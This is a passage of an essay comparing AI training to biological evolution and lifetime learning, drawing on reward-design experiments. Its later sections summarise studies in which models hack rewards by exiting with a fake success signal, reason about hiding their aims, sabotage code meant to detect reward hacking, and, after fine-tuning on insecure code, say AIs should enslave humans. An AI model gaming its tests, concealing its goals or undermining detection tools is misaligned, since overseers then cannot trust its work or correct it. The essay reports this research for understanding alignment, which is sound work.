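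Pope replied with an argument from probability. Soares believes that some general feature of learning systems causes sudden leaps. Call this claim *G*, and suppose that if *G* is true, a leap like the human one was certain. Let *q* be the chance that humans would have made the leap even if *G* were false. Then

P(*G* given the leap) = P(*G*) / (P(*G*) + (1 − P(*G*)) × *q*)

Suppose someone starts out thinking that *G* has a 20% chance of being true.

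| Chance of the human leap if *G* is false (*q*) | Chance of *G* after learning of the leap |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 20% |

Pope thinks *q* is close to 1, because culture explains the human leap without *G*. He reads Soares as needing *q* to be close to 0. Mowshowitz doesn't give a number, but his argument works for any value below 1. They disagree about how well anyone understands the leap, and a person who is unsure about that should probably treat the leap as weak evidence.

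Mowshowitz and Pope disagree less about motives than they seem to. Mowshowitz accepts that if ancestral and modern people are separate training runs, the difference in data explains why they behave differently. This doesn't reassure him, because each new AI model is also a fresh run, with new data and methods, so its motives might change in ways developers couldn't predict from the last model. Pope would answer that motives can only come from what goes into the run. If so, developers should worry less about human indifference to genes and more about those inputs.

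### What culture changed

Pope's argument depends on the explanation from culture. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disputes that explanation in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. Animals were already passing on some of what they learned. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. About 10% of the neurons in certain parts of a monkey's cortex fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Kulveit takes these "mirror" neurons as a sign that monkeys have plenty of capacity to learn by imitation. He finds it odd that animals didn't evolve to pass on more much sooner, if doing so was so valuable and their brains were already equipped for it.

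He suggests that the important event may have been the start of a second kind of evolution. Once ideas spread from brain to brain faster than they died out, they began to vary and compete, and this process led to fire, language and trade. In his toy example, an ancestor who repeats exactly the right 128 bits can cast a spell that makes it 50% fitter. A channel that carries a million bits is no use until somebody finds those 128, and then the change is sudden.

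One commenter replied that none of the animal channels can carry much general knowledge about the world without symbolic language. Kulveit said this supported his point, because language is more like a piece of code than more data, and a species could come across it suddenly. Another commenter noted that *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and then arose independently in six places. So having the brain and the means to pass on knowledge wasn't enough to start a population boom straight away.

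Kulveit's criticism makes it hard to set *q* at 1, but it doesn't show that AI will make a sudden leap. It also doesn't affect Pope's point about gradient descent, which depends on how engineers train networks and not on what happened to our ancestors. Kulveit still thinks evolution and brains are a reasonably good model for training and the learners it might produce, but he adds that evolution kept the brains of every other species mostly aligned with fitness.

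### Choosing a reward for a limited learner

Pope says that people often respond to his argument by changing the analogy so that programmers correspond to evolution. He rejects this too, because programmers choose a training method for very different reasons. But part of the comparison holds whatever their reasons, because in both cases an outer process determines what counts as reward and a learner then spends a lifetime pursuing it.

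Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made this precise. Take a learning agent *A*, a set *R* of reward functions it could have, a range of environments and a measure of fitness *F*. Give the agent one reward function *r*, put it in an environment picked at random, and let it learn for a lifetime. The record of that lifetime is its history, *h*. The best reward function is the one whose lifetimes have the highest fitness on average:

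*r*(best) = argmax E[*F*(*h*)], over all *r* in *R*

Here E is the average over environments and lifetimes, and argmax picks the *r* that makes this average largest. The agent learns only from *r* and never sees *F*.

The best reward in *R* can't do worse than the obvious choice, rewarding fitness itself, because that reward is also in *R*. It may do much better. In their simplest example, an agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for every step on which it is fed. Drinking adds no fitness, but the agent can't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step.

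Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Fed | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. When it is also thirsty, its reward is 0.04 lower per step. A drink lasts about ten steps, so it prevents a loss of roughly 0.4, a little less than the 0.5 the agent gets for one step of being fed and not thirsty. The agent therefore has a reason to drink but a stronger one to eat. Every reward function that beat the fitness-based ones penalised thirst. If the penalty was much bigger, the agent stayed near the water and didn't eat enough.

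An agent rewarded only for being fed could in principle learn that water leads to food, but only by trial and error, and its life is short. The thirst penalty builds in the fact that water matters, which is true in every environment. The agent still has to learn where the water is, because that varies.

The gap can be much larger. In a later experiment by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. When it eats a worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird can't see it from a distance. Its reward has two parts:

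reward = *a* × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + *b* × (1 − 1/*c*)

Here *c* is the number of steps since the bird last made the same move from the same place, so *b* is the weight on doing something it hasn't done lately.

| Reward | *a* | *b* | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

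The bird rewarded only for eating does worse than one that wanders about, because it assumes that what it can see is all it needs to know and keeps expecting food where it last found some. Under the best reward, a bird gets 0.989 × 0.95, or about 0.94, for a move it hasn't made for 20 steps, which is more than six times what it gets for having eaten. Someone watching this bird might correctly conclude that it cares mainly about exploring and hardly at all about worms, even though the reward was chosen purely to get worms eaten.

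In another experiment, food appeared in boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward made opening boxes attractive from the start. The agent played with empty boxes for 10,000 steps, so it had learned to open them by the time the food appeared.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, applied the idea to engineering: a designer can often get more of what she wants by giving a limited agent a goal that differs from her own. The benefit comes from the agent's limits. Singh and colleagues quote two economists, Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argued that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best if it just tried to have as many descendants as possible. Desires for food and sex are useful to an agent that understands less.

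So greater capacity can make an agent's motives out of date without changing them. A bird that could remember where it had looked would no longer need such a strong taste for novelty, but it would still have one, and it might leave a worm uneaten to see something new. People's taste for sugar is similarly out of date. Programmers who choose a reward because it helps a weak system learn may need to choose a different one when the system gets stronger.

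### Evolving goals in a simulation

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures whose goals evolved rather than being set by the programmers. The creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat and carnivores to avoid, and each inherited two small neural networks. One rated how good the creature's situation was and stayed fixed for life. The other chose its actions, and learning adjusted it so that the creature reached situations with higher ratings. Creatures that found enough food had offspring, and the rest died.

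Populations that both evolved and learned were the most likely to survive to the end of the simulation. Surprisingly, learning without evolution worked better than evolution without learning. Ackley and Littman thought this was because good goals are easier to acquire than good behaviour. A creature that can learn can do fairly well with just a liking for plants, but one that can't learn must inherit a suitable response to every arrangement of plants, walls and carnivores.

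Byrnes and Pope both describe this division of labour, and here it arose without anyone designing it. But the simulated world was tiny, and its creatures never became clever enough to find behaviour that scored well with the first network but did them no good.

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) describes a newer simulation in which agents inherit reward functions and learn during their lives. When food was too plentiful, the rewards stopped evolving. Scarcer food, or food that occasionally moved, led to smaller rewards for movement. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than rewards for normal food, presumably because agents could survive with the wrong ones. Developers may face the same problem with any motive that rarely affects a model's score, since training would do little to preserve it.

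### What a model could pick up from human text

All these agents start with a reward, but a language model in pretraining doesn't have one. Patel suggested to Sutskever that pretraining has two possible human counterparts: childhood, when people spend about fifteen years coming to understand the world before they do much useful work, and evolution, a search that lasted 3 billion years. Sutskever saw some likeness to both but said, "I don't think there is a human analog to pre-training." A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less than a model, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the same mistakes. Evolution may also have supplied something that text doesn't, such as the emotions that help people decide. Sutskever thought a model might get these from pretraining too, but he wasn't sure.

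A model could pick up something like a motive from text. If a story breaks off at "She hid the letter because", keeping track of what the woman wants and fears helps to predict the next words well. A model trained on millions of such passages learns how frightened, ambitious or generous people behave. If developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant, it may use the same knowledge to work out how such a character would behave.

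In the 2025 essay *the void*, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that developers had described this character in very little detail, so models filled in the rest from text about AIs in their training data. In February 2026 Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic set out a similar account, the persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a model to play many characters and later training selects and refines one of them. They leave open whether the network has any goals apart from the character's.

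Experiments give this account some support. Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) pretrained fairly small models on different amounts of text about AI. Adding documents about AIs that behaved badly made the models choose badly more often, while adding ones about AIs that behaved well cut the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards the model gave disturbing answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, sometimes saying that AIs should enslave humans. The same code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about who would write code like that,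 and why. A few months later Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside such a model that largely controlled the change. In ordinary text, this pattern was strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters.

Pope expects training to make a model more likely to do similar things in similar circumstances, and he thinks current models get their values much more from data than from the network's design. These experiments support his claim about data. But his expectation about similar behavior is less reassuring than it sounds, because few people would have guessed that writing bad code and enslaving humanity were similar.

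The closest biological counterpart to pretraining is probably culture, since children also pick up manners and ambitions from the people around them. But hunger, fear and affection shape how children respond to what they are told, and they can find a lesson boring or cruel. A model in pretraining has no such drives to make it resist a text.

### What rewards could add

Reinforcement learning comes later and looks more like how Singh's agents learn. If the program that scores the model's work has a flaw, training can strengthen cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

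In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether cheating of this kind changes how a model behaves elsewhere. They gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. One trick was to make the program exit with a success signal before any test could fail. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to reason about hiding its aims and to go along with people who had harmful plans. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but not on longer tasks it carried out by itself.

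The researchers then repeated the training with an added instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated just as much, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

This is a problem for the view that the reward function alone determines what a learner comes to want. The rewards and the cheating were the same in both cases, but the cheating had a different meaning in each. In the text the model had read, a programmer who cheats against orders is often dishonest in other ways, while one who cheats with permission is just playing a game. The same rewards may therefore have pushed the model towards a different character in each case.

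The experiment was partly artificial, because the researchers taught the model the tricks and picked tasks they knew to be vulnerable. It also doesn't show what much more reinforcement learning would do. Sutskever told Patel that, going by what people say online, companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. As more of a model's ability comes from rewards, its behaviour may depend less on characters in human text and become more like that of Singh's agents.

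Sutskever also thinks that when companies choose these tasks, their researchers often take inspiration from the public tests on which they want a new model to do well. Patel joked that the researchers are the ones doing the real reward hacking. If Sutskever is right, test results have become *F* in the formula, and the outer process favours rewards that improve them, whatever the company says it wants.

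### Which conclusions depend on the mapping

If training a chatbot on ratings is like evolution, ratings correspond to fitness. Humans don't care about fitness as such, which is a reason to expect that the chatbot won't care about ratings as such. It might instead want long conversations or flattered users, and pursue these even when they no longer bring good ratings. The comparison with evolution also makes a sudden leap more plausible, but only if the finished chatbot is itself a powerful learner whose learning accumulates. Kulveit observed in 2023 that GPT-4 retained nothing you had taught it once you opened another chat window. A system that kept learning for months while in use would fit the comparison much better than GPT-4 did.

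If AI training is like learning in a lifetime, ratings correspond to something like sweetness or praise. The useful evidence is then how children come to value things, not people's indifference to their genes. Most children who grow up with praise and affection become fairly decent adults, which sounds hopeful for AI, but children also have human social drives, which Byrnes thinks a good upbringing can't replace.

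If programmers play the role of evolution, they chose to reward the chatbot for high ratings, so we should first ask whether that was a good choice. The company probably wants customers who are well served and come back, and it uses ratings because they are easy to collect. Unlike evolution, its staff can think ahead, read the chatbot's answers and quickly change the reward. This comparison is therefore more hopeful than the story about genes, as long as the staff can see what has gone wrong. The reward that works best for a weak chatbot may also work poorly for a stronger successor.

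Whether AI training resembles evolution, learning in a lifetime, or neither, a learner can do well by the standard that shaped it and still want something else, as the bird with its taste for novelty did. But how someone would check for this depends on the comparison they use. Someone who compares training to evolution would watch for the moment when the chatbot gains new options, while someone who compares it to learning in a lifetime would look at what came just before each reward. For a language model, it would also make sense to look in its training text for characters who behave like that, which neither biological comparison would suggest.
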